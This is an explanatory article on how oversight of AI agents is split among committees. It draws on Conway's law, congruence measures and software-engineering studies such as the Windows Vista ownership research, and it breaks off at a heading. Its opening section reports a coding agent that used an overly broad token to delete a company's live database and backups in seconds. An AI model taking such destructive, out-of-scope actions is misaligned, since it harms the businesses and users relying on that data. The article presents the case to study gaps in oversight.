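# Organizational structure and gaps in the oversight of AI agents

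## Oversight bodies, Conway's law and how coordination gaps are measured

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies that build or use agents, and their regulators, usually divide oversight of them among several committees, teams or offices. Most of the organizational research on whether such a division leaves nobody responsible for some failures predates AI agents. Two ideas from that research recur throughout the subject. Conway's law is the claim that organizations produce designs that copy their own communication structure. Socio-technical congruence is a measure of how many of the people who need to communicate, because their work is interdependent, actually do so.

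### A failure with three causes

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion also erased the backups on the same storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

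Crane emphasized the systems around the model more than the model's decision. An access token with broad permissions let an agent working in staging, a test copy of the system, reach the live one. Railway, the cloud provider, kept the backups on the same volume as the original data, and its programming interface (API) carried out a delete command without asking for confirmation. Railway later recovered the data. According to a Railway blog post quoted by Tom's Hardware, users who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API.

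Suppose a larger company had run this agent under three committees. A security committee decides which credentials the agent may hold, a privacy committee decides which data it may reach and where copies are kept, and a deployment committee sets the conditions for going live, including which actions need confirmation. The security committee might accept a broad token because backups exist. The privacy committee might accept backups stored next to the live data because deletions take 48 hours. The deployment committee might check the delay on the dashboard without asking whether the agent uses another route. The broad token, the location of the backups and the dashboard delay are all taken from the actual incident. Each decision is defensible by itself, but the loss results from their combination, which no committee is responsible for reviewing.

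### Oversight bodies and three ways to divide their work

An oversight body is a committee, team, office or regulator with a mandate to review, approve, monitor or stop an AI agent or another product. The term covers both a company's internal safety board and a government agency. Organizations with more than one such body need a principle for dividing the work among them, and three are common.

A split by autonomy level assigns systems to oversight bodies according to how independently the systems act. One team might review assistants that only suggest changes, while another reviews agents that make changes themselves. But autonomy depends partly on settings. A user who turns off confirmation prompts moves the agent from the first team's responsibility to the second's, possibly without either team knowing.

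When oversight is divided by risk type, each body handles one kind of harm, such as cyberattacks, privacy violations or unfair treatment of customers. This lets specialists work on what they know, but it works poorly when an event involves several kinds of harm or a kind that no body was assigned. The PocketOS deletion had no attacker and leaked no personal data, so a security team and a privacy team could each have reasonably said that it was not their responsibility.

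When oversight is split by lifecycle stage, one body covers training, another covers testing before release, and a third covers operation. The weak points are the handovers, because the people who tested the model know things that the people who run it need to know. The stages may also overlap, most obviously in internal deployment, when a developer uses a model within the company, often before any public release. A release committee may still regard such a model as unfinished while hundreds of employees use it for real work.

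Organizations mix these principles (the large AI companies combine risk type with stage), and every mixture has boundaries between bodies. A single body in charge of everything would have none, but it would need all the expertise and time that the division is meant to spread out. The practical issue is what happens at the boundaries, and most writers on the subject begin with Conway's essay.

### Conway's argument

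In *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), the computer scientist Melvin Conway used "design" to mean any intellectual work that makes a whole out of diverse parts, whether the result is a weapon specification, a recommendation on a social problem or a computer program.

Conway's argument starts from the order in which design work happens. Someone sets the boundaries of the job, settles on a rough concept of the system and assigns tasks according to that concept. The groups then coordinate and combine their partial designs. The organization therefore exists before the design and has already ruled out some possibilities, because two groups with no channel between them cannot work out a solution that needs them both. Each further delegation narrows the range again, and Conway concluded that no design group is "both organized and unbiased".

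Conway then compared two graphs. In the graph of the system, the nodes are its parts and the lines are the connections between them. In the graph of the organization, the nodes are the groups that designed those parts and the lines are channels of communication. For any two parts x and y, some group X designed x and some group Y, possibly the same one, designed y. If x and y interact in a way that matters to how the system works, X and Y must have communicated to agree on an interface, a specification of how the parts connect. If x and y do not interact, X and Y had nothing to negotiate, so the graph of the organization has no line between them either.

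The lines in the system's graph therefore correspond to lines in the organization's graph. Mathematicians call this structure-preserving relationship a homomorphism. The two graphs are identical if each part had its own design group, but if one group designed several parts, those parts share a single node in the organization's graph.

Many different designs can usually do the same job, so if the design has to match the organization, the organization's structure in effect determines which one gets built. Conway's best-known example is a research contractor that had eight people to write two compilers, which are programs that translate code into machine instructions. The firm put five people on the COBOL compiler, which ran in five phases, and three on the ALGOL compiler, which ran in three.

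Conway expected the effect to grow with the size of the organization. The number of possible communication channels rises roughly as half the square of the number of people, so eight people form 28 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Managers have to restrict communication so that people can get work done, and they tend to restrict it to the lines of command, which leads the product to resemble the organization chart. Conway advised organizing a design effort according to the need for communication, and keeping the organization flexible because that need changes whenever the concept of the system changes.

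### Where the law is weak

Conway put the word "proof" in quotation marks. In a footnote, he allowed that the claim might be trivial, depending on how one defines meaningful negotiation, or might only reflect how rarely one design group compromises its own design for another group.

When studying failures, the vulnerable step in Conway's argument is the inference that if two parts of a system interact, the groups that built them must have negotiated. This holds for intended interactions, but parts also interact in ways nobody anticipated and so nobody negotiated. For example, probably nobody designed how a staging token, a shared storage volume and an immediate delete command would behave together. The converse inference is also unreliable, because groups may talk for unrelated reasons, such as sharing a corridor, when their products have no connection.

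Conway's law has less evidence behind it than its fame suggests. *An Evolutionary Perspective on Socio-Technical Congruence*, by Betz, Moss and colleagues, reports an analysis of 76 papers, drawn from a 2012 search for work that cites Conway's essay. Forty-four discussed the law, but only 15 reported evidence for or against its validity. More of that evidence supported the law than contradicted it, but the amount and even the direction depended on how researchers defined the structures of the product and the organization and measured the fit between them. The review describes later work by Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark in which a product's structure also shapes the organization around it, so a match between the two does not show which came first.

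### From designers to overseers

Conway wrote about people who design things, and oversight bodies often do other work, but his definition of design covers some of what they do. He counted the US federal government as a design organization because it designs laws, treaties and policies, and in a note written 42 years after publication he suggested applying the principle to the way governments deal with poverty. By the same reasoning, a committee that writes the rules for an agent's permissions, specifies an approval step or orders a monitoring tool is designing part of the controls around the agent. A committee that only hears a presentation and votes yes or no designs nothing, so Conway's argument does not apply to it, even if the vote is important.

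An oversight body is therefore a designer in Conway's sense only insofar as it designs controls. Applied to such bodies, the law supports predictions only about the controls, because the agent's structure comes from the engineers who built it. It predicts that controls requiring two bodies to agree will tend to be missing where those bodies do not communicate. One such control is a rule that an agent may hold deletion rights only where the backups are on a separate volume. In the imaginary company above, the security committee is responsible for one half of that rule and the privacy committee for the other.

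Conway's point about the order of events also applies to oversight. A company that sets up its committees before it knows how its agents fail has already narrowed the controls it is likely to devise. But a missing control does harm only if the system has a failure mode (a particular way it can go wrong) that calls for it, and Conway's law can't be used to identify those failure modes.

### How congruence works

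In 2006, software researchers proposed a way to measure how well an organization's communication fits its work, which Conway had not offered. *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, by Cataldo and Herbsleb, gives the formal definition, which uses two matrices, or tables of numbers.

The task assignment matrix, T_A, has a row for each person or group and a column for each task, with a 1 where the person or group handles the task. The task dependency matrix, T_D, has a row and a column for each task, with a nonzero entry where two tasks depend on each other. In the software projects Cataldo and Herbsleb studied, the tasks were source-code files. A developer counted as handling a file if they had changed it, and two files counted as dependent on each other if developers had changed them together in earlier work.

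Multiplying these matrices gives the coordination requirements:

C_R = T_A × T_D × T_Aᵀ

The raised T means that the matrix is transposed, with its rows and columns swapped. The first multiplication lists, for each group, the tasks that its own tasks depend on. The second replaces those tasks with the groups that handle them. Each entry of C_R is the number of dependencies that link one group's tasks to another's, or their total weight if the dependencies are weighted. A nonzero entry is a coordination requirement, meaning that the two groups need to communicate.

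A further matrix, C_A, records who actually communicates with whom. Congruence is then a simple fraction:

congruence = required pairs that communicate ÷ all required pairs

Wagstrom and Herbsleb's *Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence* adds two simplifications that suit committees well. It reduces every entry to 0 or 1 and sets the diagonal to zero, so that a group's need to coordinate with itself does not count. The result lies between 0 and 1. If no pair has to communicate, the denominator is zero and the fraction is undefined.

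Measuring coordination gaps also requires deciding what counts as communication. Cataldo and Herbsleb tried several measures: belonging to the same team, working at the same site, commenting on the same change request, and mentioning the same piece of work in chat. Sharing a team or site shows only that two people had the opportunity to talk. The equivalents for committees would be joint meetings, shared members, or copies of each other's reports, and some of these are likewise stronger evidence of communication than others.

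### A worked example

Take the three imaginary committees again: R for security review, P for privacy and D for deployment. R owns credentials (item 1), P owns data access (item 2) and D owns release settings (item 3). The company runs several agents that send each other instructions and files, and no committee owns those messages (item 4). The assignment matrix T_A is:

| | 1 Credentials | 2 Data access | 3 Release settings | 4 Messages between agents |
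|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Five pairs of items depend on each other. Credentials determine which data an agent can open (1–2), and the release settings determine which credentials it receives (1–3). An agent can pass a credential to another agent in a message (1–4), or pass on data that the other should not have (2–4). The release settings also decide which agents may contact each other at all (3–4). That gives the dependency matrix T_D:

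| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The multiplication yields two required pairs. R and P must communicate because of dependency 1–2, and R and D because of dependency 1–3. P and D do not need to communicate, since items 2 and 3 do not depend on each other. Suppose R meets regularly with both P and D, but P and D never meet each other. Both required pairs communicate, so congruence is 2/2.

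Now the company notices that nobody is handling the messages and assigns item 4 to D, so the last row of T_A becomes 0, 0, 1, 1. Dependency 2–4 now links P's work to D's, which makes P–D a required pair. The R–D entry also rises from 1 to 2, because dependencies 1–3 and 1–4 now both link those committees, but the pair still counts once. Two of the three required pairs communicate, so congruence has fallen to 2/3, even though the company is better off because someone is now responsible for the messages.

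The first score was so good because the column for item 4 contained only zeros. Multiplying by zero removed the three of the five dependencies that involved item 4. P and D already had a reason to talk, since data can leak through messages that the release settings permit, but the calculation could not include that reason until the messages had an owner.

D is not the only candidate, and the alternatives come out differently if nobody changes the meeting schedule:

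| Who owns item 4 | Required pairs | Congruence | Items with an owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | R–P, R–D | 2/2 | 3 of 4 |
| D | R–P, R–D, P–D | 2/3 | 4 of 4 |
| R | R–P, R–D | 2/2 | 4 of 4 |
| A new committee, M | R–P, R–D, R–M, P–M, D–M | 2/5 | 4 of 4 |

Congruence is the same whether nobody is responsible for the messages or R is, so a manager who looked only at that number could not tell whether the division of work had a gap. A new committee adds three coordination requirements and has the lowest congruence until its members start meeting the other committees, even though it sounds like the most thorough response. R looks like the best owner here because it already talks to both of the other committees. The calculation does not measure whether R's members understand messages between agents well enough to judge them.

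Congruence is a way to find coordination problems among tasks that have owners. Tasks without owners need a separate coverage check, which is easy to do by summing each column of T_A. A sum of zero means that no committee owns the task. A sum above 1 is also worth checking, because two committees that share a task may each assume that the other is dealing with it. Making the list of columns is harder. A failure mode that nobody thought of has no column, so the check will miss it. If a company compiles the list from its committees' existing mandates, everything on it will have an owner. The list has to come from another source, such as past incidents, tests of the agent, or an inventory of what the agent's tools allow it to do.

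The measure has other limits that matter for committees. *The Study of Socio-technical Coordination Using A Socio-technical Congruence Model* (Kwan, 2011) points out that the measure treats a gap as all or nothing, so a pair with ten shared dependencies and one conversation looks the same as a pair with one dependency and daily contact. It also omits people who have no technical task but carry information between those who do. A secretary who attends all three committees could do much of what a P–D meeting would do without appearing in T_A. Kwan cites at least one project that succeeded despite its gaps, and software studies have given mixed results on whether higher congruence goes with fewer failures. A low score is best read as a reason to ask two groups what they know about each other's work.

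### Four kinds of gap

In the worked example, nobody owns one of the tasks, and two committees do not talk to each other. A congruence calculation would miss two other faults that are common in practice.

An *ownership gap* is a failure mode that no oversight body has the duty to handle. For example, no body was responsible for the messages between agents until D took them on. Survey evidence suggests that unclear ownership of AI is fairly common, at least at the top of companies. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a survey of 514 chief information security officers by the advisory firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search. Between 15% and 19% of them, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable for AI governance. Where one was, it was most often the security chief in companies with under $1 billion in revenue,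 the chief information officer in those with between $1 billion and $10 billion, and a head of AI in the largest, though only 22% gave that answer even there. The survey is weaker evidence of ownership gaps than it looks, because a committee may do the job well where no single executive is accountable, and a company that has such an executive may still have overlooked a particular failure mode.

A *coordination gap* exists when two bodies have responsibilities that depend on each other but do not communicate about them. P and D have one as soon as D owns the messages. Monthly meetings about budgets would not narrow the gap, although they would connect P and D in the meeting calendar and raise congruence to 3/3. Wagstrom and Herbsleb acknowledge the same difficulty in their data on programmers, where it is hard to know whether two people who exchanged messages were coordinating the work in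 question.

In an *information gap*, a body is responsible for a failure mode but does not receive the facts it needs to notice it. A coordination gap often causes this. For example, D approves a setting that lets agents exchange files but does not tell P, and customer records start to move between agents while P believes that its access rules are holding. The missing facts may also sit outside every oversight body, with a supplier or with an engineer who has no reason to think a committee would want them. If a deployment committee at one of Railway's customers had seen only the dashboard, with its 48-hour delay, it would have had an information gap about the API, however well it communicated with the customer's other committees.

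An *authority gap* remains when a body is responsible and informed but lacks the power to act. Even if the same committee had learned how the API behaved, only Railway could have changed it. The committee could have asked for backups to be kept elsewhere, if it had the authority to require the spending. Security chiefs regularly complain of this gap within companies. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that they may take the blame for AI incidents they cannot prevent, and cites experts who want their authority to match their accountability. Some limits on authority are deliberate. Conway noted that public bodies often have policies that discourage a group from acting on its own recommendations. There are good reasons to separate advice from execution, but the separation creates a gap when nobody else acts on the advice.

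One failure can involve several of these gaps at once, or none of them, since a body may have the duty, the facts and the power and still make a bad decision. A fair test for an ownership gap compares the mandates as they stood before the failure with a description of the failure at the same level of detail. After the event, it is easy to describe a failure so narrowly that no mandate could have covered it. No committee's terms of reference will mention "deletion by a coding agent, through an API, of backups on the same volume as the live data", but if the terms include "loss of customer data", it would be wrong to call that failure an ownership gap.

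That test does not settle the PocketOS case. It would be an ownership gap if nobody at Railway had the duty to think about deletions through the API. It would be a coordination gap if the people behind the dashboard and the people behind the API did not discuss the 48-hour delay. It would be an ordinary decision that turned out badly if someone knew that the dashboard and the API differed and decided that programmers wanted commands to take effect at once. All three explanations fit the technical facts, and choosing between them would take evidence about who at Railway had which duty and who knew what.

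## Company software projects and a 25-project test that found no effect

After most failures, it is hard to find out who knew what and who talked to whom. Software projects are an exception because programmers' tools record who changed which file and often who discussed the change. Researchers have used these records to test whether failures are rarer where congruence is higher. Early research at two companies found that they were, but later studies found an effect that depended on the kind of work, a negative effect, or no effect.

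### Failures and speed in two companies

Cataldo and Herbsleb picked two projects that differed in almost every respect. Project A built a data storage product at a company less than two years old when the records began. Its 114 developers worked in eight teams at three North American sites and resolved 8,257 change requests (units of work such as a bug fix or a new feature) in 39 months. Project B, which had much more established procedures, made software that runs inside cars. It had 380 developers in 37 teams at eight sites in Europe and India. They resolved 4,170 change requests in 65 months, and 2,340 of those involved more than one team. In both projects, every component of the software belonged to exactly one team, so no component formally lacked an owner.

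The researchers could measure shared teams (structural congruence) and shared sites (geographical congruence) in both projects, but only project A had usable records of comments and chat. Project B's developers mostly used phone calls and email, which the researchers could not collect. Three raters who did not know the research questions read the chat logs. As a check, all three read the same tenth of the requests, and their results matched in 98.2% of cases.

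To study failures, Cataldo and Herbsleb recorded whether developers had changed each source-code file to fix a defect found after release. Such defects were too rare in project B, where one could force a vehicle recall, so for that project they used defects found in integration and system testing. Their model controlled for the file's length, the average size of changes to it, the number of files it depended on, how densely those files depended on each other (clustering), and how many coordination requirements its most connected developer had.

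| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Structural congruence, lowest to highest observed | 0.156 to 0.421 | 0.009 to 0.891 |
| Change in a file's estimated probability of a defect over that range | −18.6% | −7.6% |
| Same, for clustering from lowest to highest | −71.6% | −90.4% |

The percentages are relative. For clustering in project A, for example, the estimated probability fell from 0.88 to 0.25. Structural congruence mattered in both projects, but far less than the layout of the code. It mattered more in the younger project, where a fairly small rise in congruence was associated with a larger drop in defects. Working at the same site was associated with fewer defects only in project B. Comments and chat were both associated with fewer defects in project A.

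After allowing for the size of the change, the team's workload, the number of sites and the developers' experience with the code and with each other, the researchers also found that developers resolved requests in fewer days when congruence was higher. Adding structural and geographical congruence to the model raised its adjusted R², a measure of how much of the variation it accounts for, by 6% in project A and 14% in project B. Each measure of congruence had a small effect by itself, but together they ranked second among the factors that shortened the work in project A and third in project B, behind experience.

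These are correlations, and the same-team result may not be due to communication. If everyone whose work is connected is on one team, the change is probably well contained, and contained changes may go wrong less often however much people talk. The controls for dependencies remove some of this problem but probably not all of it. The comments and chat logs are better evidence about communication, but they come from one young company.

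### Coordination requirements that keep changing

A team structure that fits the work now may not fit it a few months later. Cataldo and Herbsleb report that in their 2006 study with Wagstrom and Carley, coordination requirements changed substantially from week to week, and a sizeable share of them crossed team boundaries. In their later study, an average developer in project A had 27.2 coordination requirements each month, of which 2.9 had not existed the month before. In project B, 5.3 out of 25.8 were new.

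In a few of the months, the share of coordination requirements that were new surged above those averages to more than 30%. In project A, this happened around the time that developers were working on core features that touched about three components per task instead of the usual two. The researchers found no explanation for the surges in project B, so a manager could hardly have planned for them. Among the new requirements that crossed team boundaries, 18.2% in project A and 15.1% in project B were between developers who had not needed to coordinate for at least three months.

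Structural congruence fell in both projects as they aged, because new dependencies appeared between components that belonged to different teams while the teams stayed the same. In project A, a small group of 18 developers, who made half of all the changes, compensated by becoming good at finding the right people through chat and comments. The other developers used the same tools but never reached high congruence through them.

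The usual defence is modular design, which splits a product into components that interact only through a few fixed rules, so that each team can work mostly alone. Cataldo and Herbsleb cite several studies in which teams using this approach overestimated their independence and had many more problems when they combined their components. Modular design is also a poor fit for features that cut across components and for products whose requirements become clear only during the work. In *Synchronizing Development Teams with Drifting Software Systems*, Tiwana and Safadi (2026) argue that research on information systems still relies on static models that miss how systems drift over time.

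### Communication as a sign of trouble

At IBM, higher congruence sometimes went with worse results. In *Does Socio-Technical Congruence Have an Effect on Software Build Success?*, Kwan, Schröter and Damian (2011) studied 151 developers at seven sites who were making Rational Team Concert, a tool for collaborative programming. They looked at builds, which compile the current code into a working program and test it. They treated two developers as needing to coordinate if both had changed the same file for a build, and as communicating if both had commented on the same work item.

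Kwan, whose dissertation gives the fuller account, analyzed 191 builds, of which 131 succeeded. Higher congruence was associated with a higher chance of success in continuous builds, which combined one site's latest changes with stable components from elsewhere, but with a lower chance in integration builds, which combined the latest components from every site. The result for integration builds is shaky because there were only 14 of them and the model had 19 variables. When Kwan used a simpler model that did not let the effect of congruence vary by type of build, the effect was not significant.

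In 32 builds, none of the developers who needed to coordinate had done so through comments, yet 30 of those builds succeeded, so recorded communication was not necessary for a build to work. In another 28 builds, all the developers who needed to coordinate had done so through comments, and 26 succeeded. Both groups did much better than the average build, probably because many of these builds were small. A build with only one pair of developers who needed to coordinate always falls into one of the two groups, and builds with few contributors failed less often anyway.

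Kwan and colleagues also found larger coordination gaps in successful builds than in failed ones, the reverse of what they had expected. Kwan suggests that developers wrote more comments when they ran into problems, so the difficult builds had both more communication and more failures. Similarly, people who see a doctor every week are usually in worse health than people who never go.

A much larger study, Adaba (2026), *Development Bursts, Socio-Technical Congruence, and Delivery Reliability in Distributed Open-Source Software Projects*, supports the same conclusion. It examined 45,981 bursts of activity in 6,401 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A burst is a period when a project's developers submit changes much faster than usual. Adaba measured whether developers whose work was linked through pull requests (proposed changes that others review) also communicated during the burst.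 The measure of delivery combined how fast developers resolved issues, how many they closed, and the ratio of closed issues to new ones. Adaba compared bursts within the same project to remove the influence of project traits that stayed constant.

Before any adjustment, congruence and delivery had a weak positive correlation of 0.11. Once Adaba controlled for workload, burst length, work complexity and team experience, the relationship turned negative (coefficient −0.137). Congruence in one burst did not predict delivery in the next. High congruence during a burst may partly reflect how much coordination the work demanded, and demanding work is slower to deliver. This explanation is more plausible than coordination doing harm, which Adaba does not conclude. Bursts that involved more people and more parts of the code had slightly lower congruence and worse delivery, and experienced teams coped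 better with that complexity.

The article is less careful with earlier research. Adaba cites Kwan and colleagues as showing that misalignment predicts build failures, but they found this only for some types of build and found the opposite for others. Such summaries make the evidence for congruence look more uniform than it is.

### No effect in 25 open-source projects

*In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) reports the most thorough negative result. The study followed 25 open-source projects, including the data-processing systems Hadoop and Spark, most of them for many years. The projects ranged in size from 25 developers to about 1,350.

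The researchers divided each project's history into three-month periods and looked for pairs of developers who had changed the same file, or two different files that depended on each other. They then checked whether each pair had also communicated by mailing list or in the project's issue tracker. They scored each file's congruence by comparing the cases with communication to those without. Because the definition of a dependency might affect the result, they tried three: files that developers changed together, files whose code referred to each other, and files with similar wording in their comments.

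Mauerer and colleagues first checked that the patterns were not accidental. They shuffled the connections in each network many times and found that the real networks had very different numbers of both patterns. The score therefore captured something about how people worked. It had almost no relationship with either measure of quality, which were the number of bugs per line of code and churn, the number of lines that developers changed. (A file that needs constant rewriting is often a poor one.)

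Mauerer and colleagues tried statistical models ranging from ordinary regression to methods that allow for curved relationships or choose the useful variables automatically. In the models that covered all 25 projects, congruence rarely accounted for more than 10% of the combined weight of all the factors, and often for less than 5%. Higher congruence went with better quality in some periods and worse quality in others. The length of a file and the number of developers who worked on it were much better predictors. Comparing congruence with quality three months earlier or later made no difference. Mauerer and colleagues advise managers who want fewer bugs to work on things such as testing and coding practices before trying to optimize who talks to whom.

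### Why the studies disagree

One possible explanation is that companies and open-source projects differ. In a company, managers assign the work, and a developer may have to change code they barely know. Open-source contributors have more freedom to choose tasks they can handle alone, and most of their discussions are public. Mauerer and colleagues consider the difference minor because companies now use many of the same tools and components, but this argument applies less well to who assigns the work.

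Still, the results do not divide neatly between commercial and open-source projects. The IBM project was commercial, but its results were mixed. Among open-source studies, *File-level socio-technical congruence and its relationship with bug proneness in OSS projects* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2019) found a relationship in five projects, and Cataldo and Herbsleb cite work by Wagstrom and others that linked congruence to individual performance. How tightly the code is connected may matter more than who employs the developers. IBM's product was modular, and all the projects in the 25-project study were moderately coupled. Mauerer and colleagues say that a stronger effect might appear in very tightly coupled projects.

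The choice of measures explains part of the conflict. Cataldo and Herbsleb asked whether a file had any defect at all, while Mauerer and colleagues counted bugs per line. The company study also relied heavily on shared teams and sites, which the open-source study did not use. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of missing links between developers was more closely related to bugs than the congruence ratio. This makes sense, because a file missing one link out of two has the same ratio as a file missing fifty out of a hundred. But files with more developers also tend to have more missing links, and they have more bugs anyway. Mauerer and colleagues tried a score based on the difference between the two counts, adjusted for file length, and still found no meaningful effect.

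Mauerer and colleagues think the disagreement is mostly about the size of the effect. In earlier work by Cataldo's group on how long change requests took, the coefficient for structural congruence was −0.05, compared with −0.4 for the priority of the request and 0.31 for the size of the change. They point out that changing a request's priority takes one click, while reorganizing teams takes much more effort. Priority is an unfair comparison, since moving one request to the front of the queue delays the others and makes nobody more productive. But congruence also looks minor next to the size of the change, which is a fair comparison. These figures concern speed, however, so they do not explain away the 18.6% difference in defects in project A.

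The hardest problem to rule out is that developers may have communicated without leaving a record. At IBM, the average build had recorded communication for only a third of the required pairs, and Kwan had no data on phone calls, instant messages or conversations in person. The tool also notified developers of each other's changes, so they could adjust their work without talking. At least one project in the 25-project study had even less recorded communication. In a three-month period of the database project HBase, the typical file had no recorded communication between the developers who needed to coordinate over it. The published averages imply that at most about a tenth of the cases that called for communication had any on record.

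Random gaps in the records usually make a relationship look weaker than it is, so they could hide a modest benefit. Mauerer and colleagues reply that open-source developers are unlikely to do much of their work through private channels, and that adding the issue tracker to the mailing lists hardly changed their results. But the mailing lists and issue tracker are both public, written records, so agreement between them is weak evidence about private chats and calls, or about what developers learn from reading each other's code.

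None of these studies applied the same measure to both company and open-source projects, so they cannot show how much each explanation contributes. The most reasonable conclusion is that congruence has at most a modest effect on software failures, probably larger in new products, and that this effect is hard to detect because people communicate more when work is going badly.

### From programmers to committees

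The sizes of these effects do not transfer to oversight bodies. A programmer may complete several changes in a month and learn the same day whether the build works, whereas a committee may issue one ruling a month, and a year may pass before anyone discovers that it was wrong.

But rulings do depend on each other, as the decisions about the token and the backups did in the imaginary company described earlier. Software researchers can infer dependencies from thousands of past changes. Committees make too few rulings for that, so they would have to record the facts and other rulings each decision relies on. Anyone who later learned that the 48-hour delay on deletions did not apply to the API could then look up which rulings to reopen.

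Infrequent meetings are a problem if the dependencies among rulings change quickly. In the two company projects, roughly 11% and 21% of a developer's coordination requirements were new in an average month. Committee mandates change more slowly than code, but the tools and permissions of the agents that committees oversee may change as quickly as code. If two committees meet in January and again in April, a dependency that appears in February can go unnoticed for two months unless staff are assigned to look for it and allowed to raise it between meetings.

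Committees may also lack programmers' substitutes for conversation. IBM's developers could see each other's work in a shared system, which probably helps explain why builds succeeded without any comments. If committees keep their drafts and reasoning to themselves, silence between them is a worse sign than silence between programmers. A shared register of rulings that notifies other committees of changes might replace some meetings, although none of these studies tested one. The findings on modular design are another reason for such a register. A privacy committee that regards credentials as entirely another group's responsibility has no reason to ask about them, and that attitude becomes more natural as a company separates the mandates for privacy and credentials more cleanly.

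Inviting everyone to every meeting may not help. At IBM, builds with more than 30 contributors had an estimated chance of success below 10%, and Kwan suspects this was partly because coordinating so many people took so much effort. The number of meetings committees hold with each other is also a poor way to judge them. If committees behave like IBM's developers, they will meet most when something has already gone wrong, so the pairs that meet most may also have the most incidents.

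A company could not easily tell from its own records whether better coordination between its committees was reducing incidents. Suppose it had ten serious incidents with agents in a year, and better coordination reduced them by 18.6%, the largest reduction Cataldo and Herbsleb estimated for structural congruence. It would then expect about eight the next year, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

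## Windows Vista: failures in components with scattered ownership

Ten incidents a year are too few to show whether a reorganization worked. Microsoft had far more data on Windows Vista, its 2007 operating system, which had thousands of program files and millions of users. *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) examined whether files failed more often when many parts of the company had worked on them. The study needed only the organization chart and a log of who had edited what, whereas studies of who communicates with whom depend on records of conversations.

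The study covered 3,404 binaries, which are compiled files such as programs and shared libraries. Several thousand engineers had worked on their source code, which had more than 50 million lines. For each binary, the researchers counted the failures in the first six months after release.

### Tracing edits up the organization chart

Nagappan and colleagues devised eight measures. Three are counts of the edits to a binary, the engineers who made them and still worked at Microsoft, and the engineers who made them but had since left. The other five describe how widely the work was spread across the hierarchy.

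*Depth of master ownership* is how far down the hierarchy a single manager's group accounts for more than 75% of the edits to a component. The researchers call that manager the master owner. Someone close to the code oversees most of the work on it if the master owner runs a small team, but not if only a senior executive's organization is big enough to reach 75%.

The *organization intersection factor* is the number of large organizations within the company that each made more than 10% of the edits.

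To illustrate, the researchers invented a company in which 32 engineers had edited a file called A.dll 250 times. The company's three organizations made 200, 40 and 10 of those edits. In the organization that made 200, the group under one manager, two levels below the head, made 190. That is 76% of the total, so this manager is the master owner. The intersection factor counts the organizations that made more than 25 edits, so here it is 2.

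Because the measures use thresholds, a small difference in edits can change the result. If three of the 190 edits had come from another group, the share would have been 74.8% and the master owner would have been someone more senior. A.dll has a clear master owner, but only five of its 32 engineers were in that manager's group. The other 27 made the remaining 60 edits. A few very productive engineers can make a binary look better owned than it is, so another of the eight measures captures this spread of contributors.

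### How well the measures predicted failures

The researchers used all eight measures in a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to flag failure-prone binaries. They judged the model by its precision, the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone, and its recall, the share of failure-prone binaries that it flagged. Both matter because a model that flagged every binary would have perfect recall but would not separate failure-prone binaries from the rest.

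Nagappan and colleagues built the model on a random two-thirds of the binaries, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 50 times. Precision averaged 87% and recall 84%. They then compared it, across all the binaries, with models that used more traditional information:

| Information in the model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Code churn (how much and how often the code changed) | 78.6% | 79.9% |
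| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Test coverage | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

At these rates, if 100 binaries were failure-prone, the organizational model would find 84 of them and raise about 13 false alarms, while the churn model would find 80 and raise about 22. The test coverage model would raise even fewer false alarms but find only 54.

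The organizational model is only partly about organization. It includes the number of engineers and the number of edits, which is also one of the three churn measures. Caglayan, Turhan and colleagues suggest in *Merits of Organizational Metrics in Defect Prediction* (2015) that both counts could be seen as churn. Nagappan and colleagues did not publish how much each measure contributed, so the model may have been accurate largely because it identified binaries with many edits and many editors, wherever those editors sat in the hierarchy. *Organizational Complexity Within Microsoft*, a section of the O'Reilly book *Making Software*, therefore goes too far in concluding that in Vista's case you would learn more about bugs from how the programmers were organized than from the code.

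### Prediction and cause

Scattered ownership may have predicted failures without causing them. Many teams will edit a binary that much of the operating system relies on, and it might fail just as often if one team did all the work. Engineers from several organizations can also be brought in to repair a binary that already has serious problems. In either case, putting everyone under one manager would improve the binary's ownership scores without preventing any failures. The researchers compared the organizational and code models separately, so they did not show whether scattered edits still predicted failures among binaries of similar complexity.

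Vista's developers worked in 59 buildings on three continents, but physical distance mattered little. *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2009) compared binaries developed at a single location with those developed at several. Binaries developed across distant sites had 9.2% more failures. Controlling for the number of developers reduced the difference to 4.6%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Adding the number of developers to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 2% to 33%.

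Managers and senior developers gave Bird and colleagues several possible reasons why distance had little effect. Engineers at different sites sometimes had the same direct manager, who could introduce them to each other and spot poor coordination early. Experienced staff had moved from the US headquarters to the Indian site, and the sites held frequent calls and used the same tools. The researchers did not test these explanations, but shared managers would help explain why organizational structure apparently mattered more than distance.

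### Attempts to repeat the ownership result

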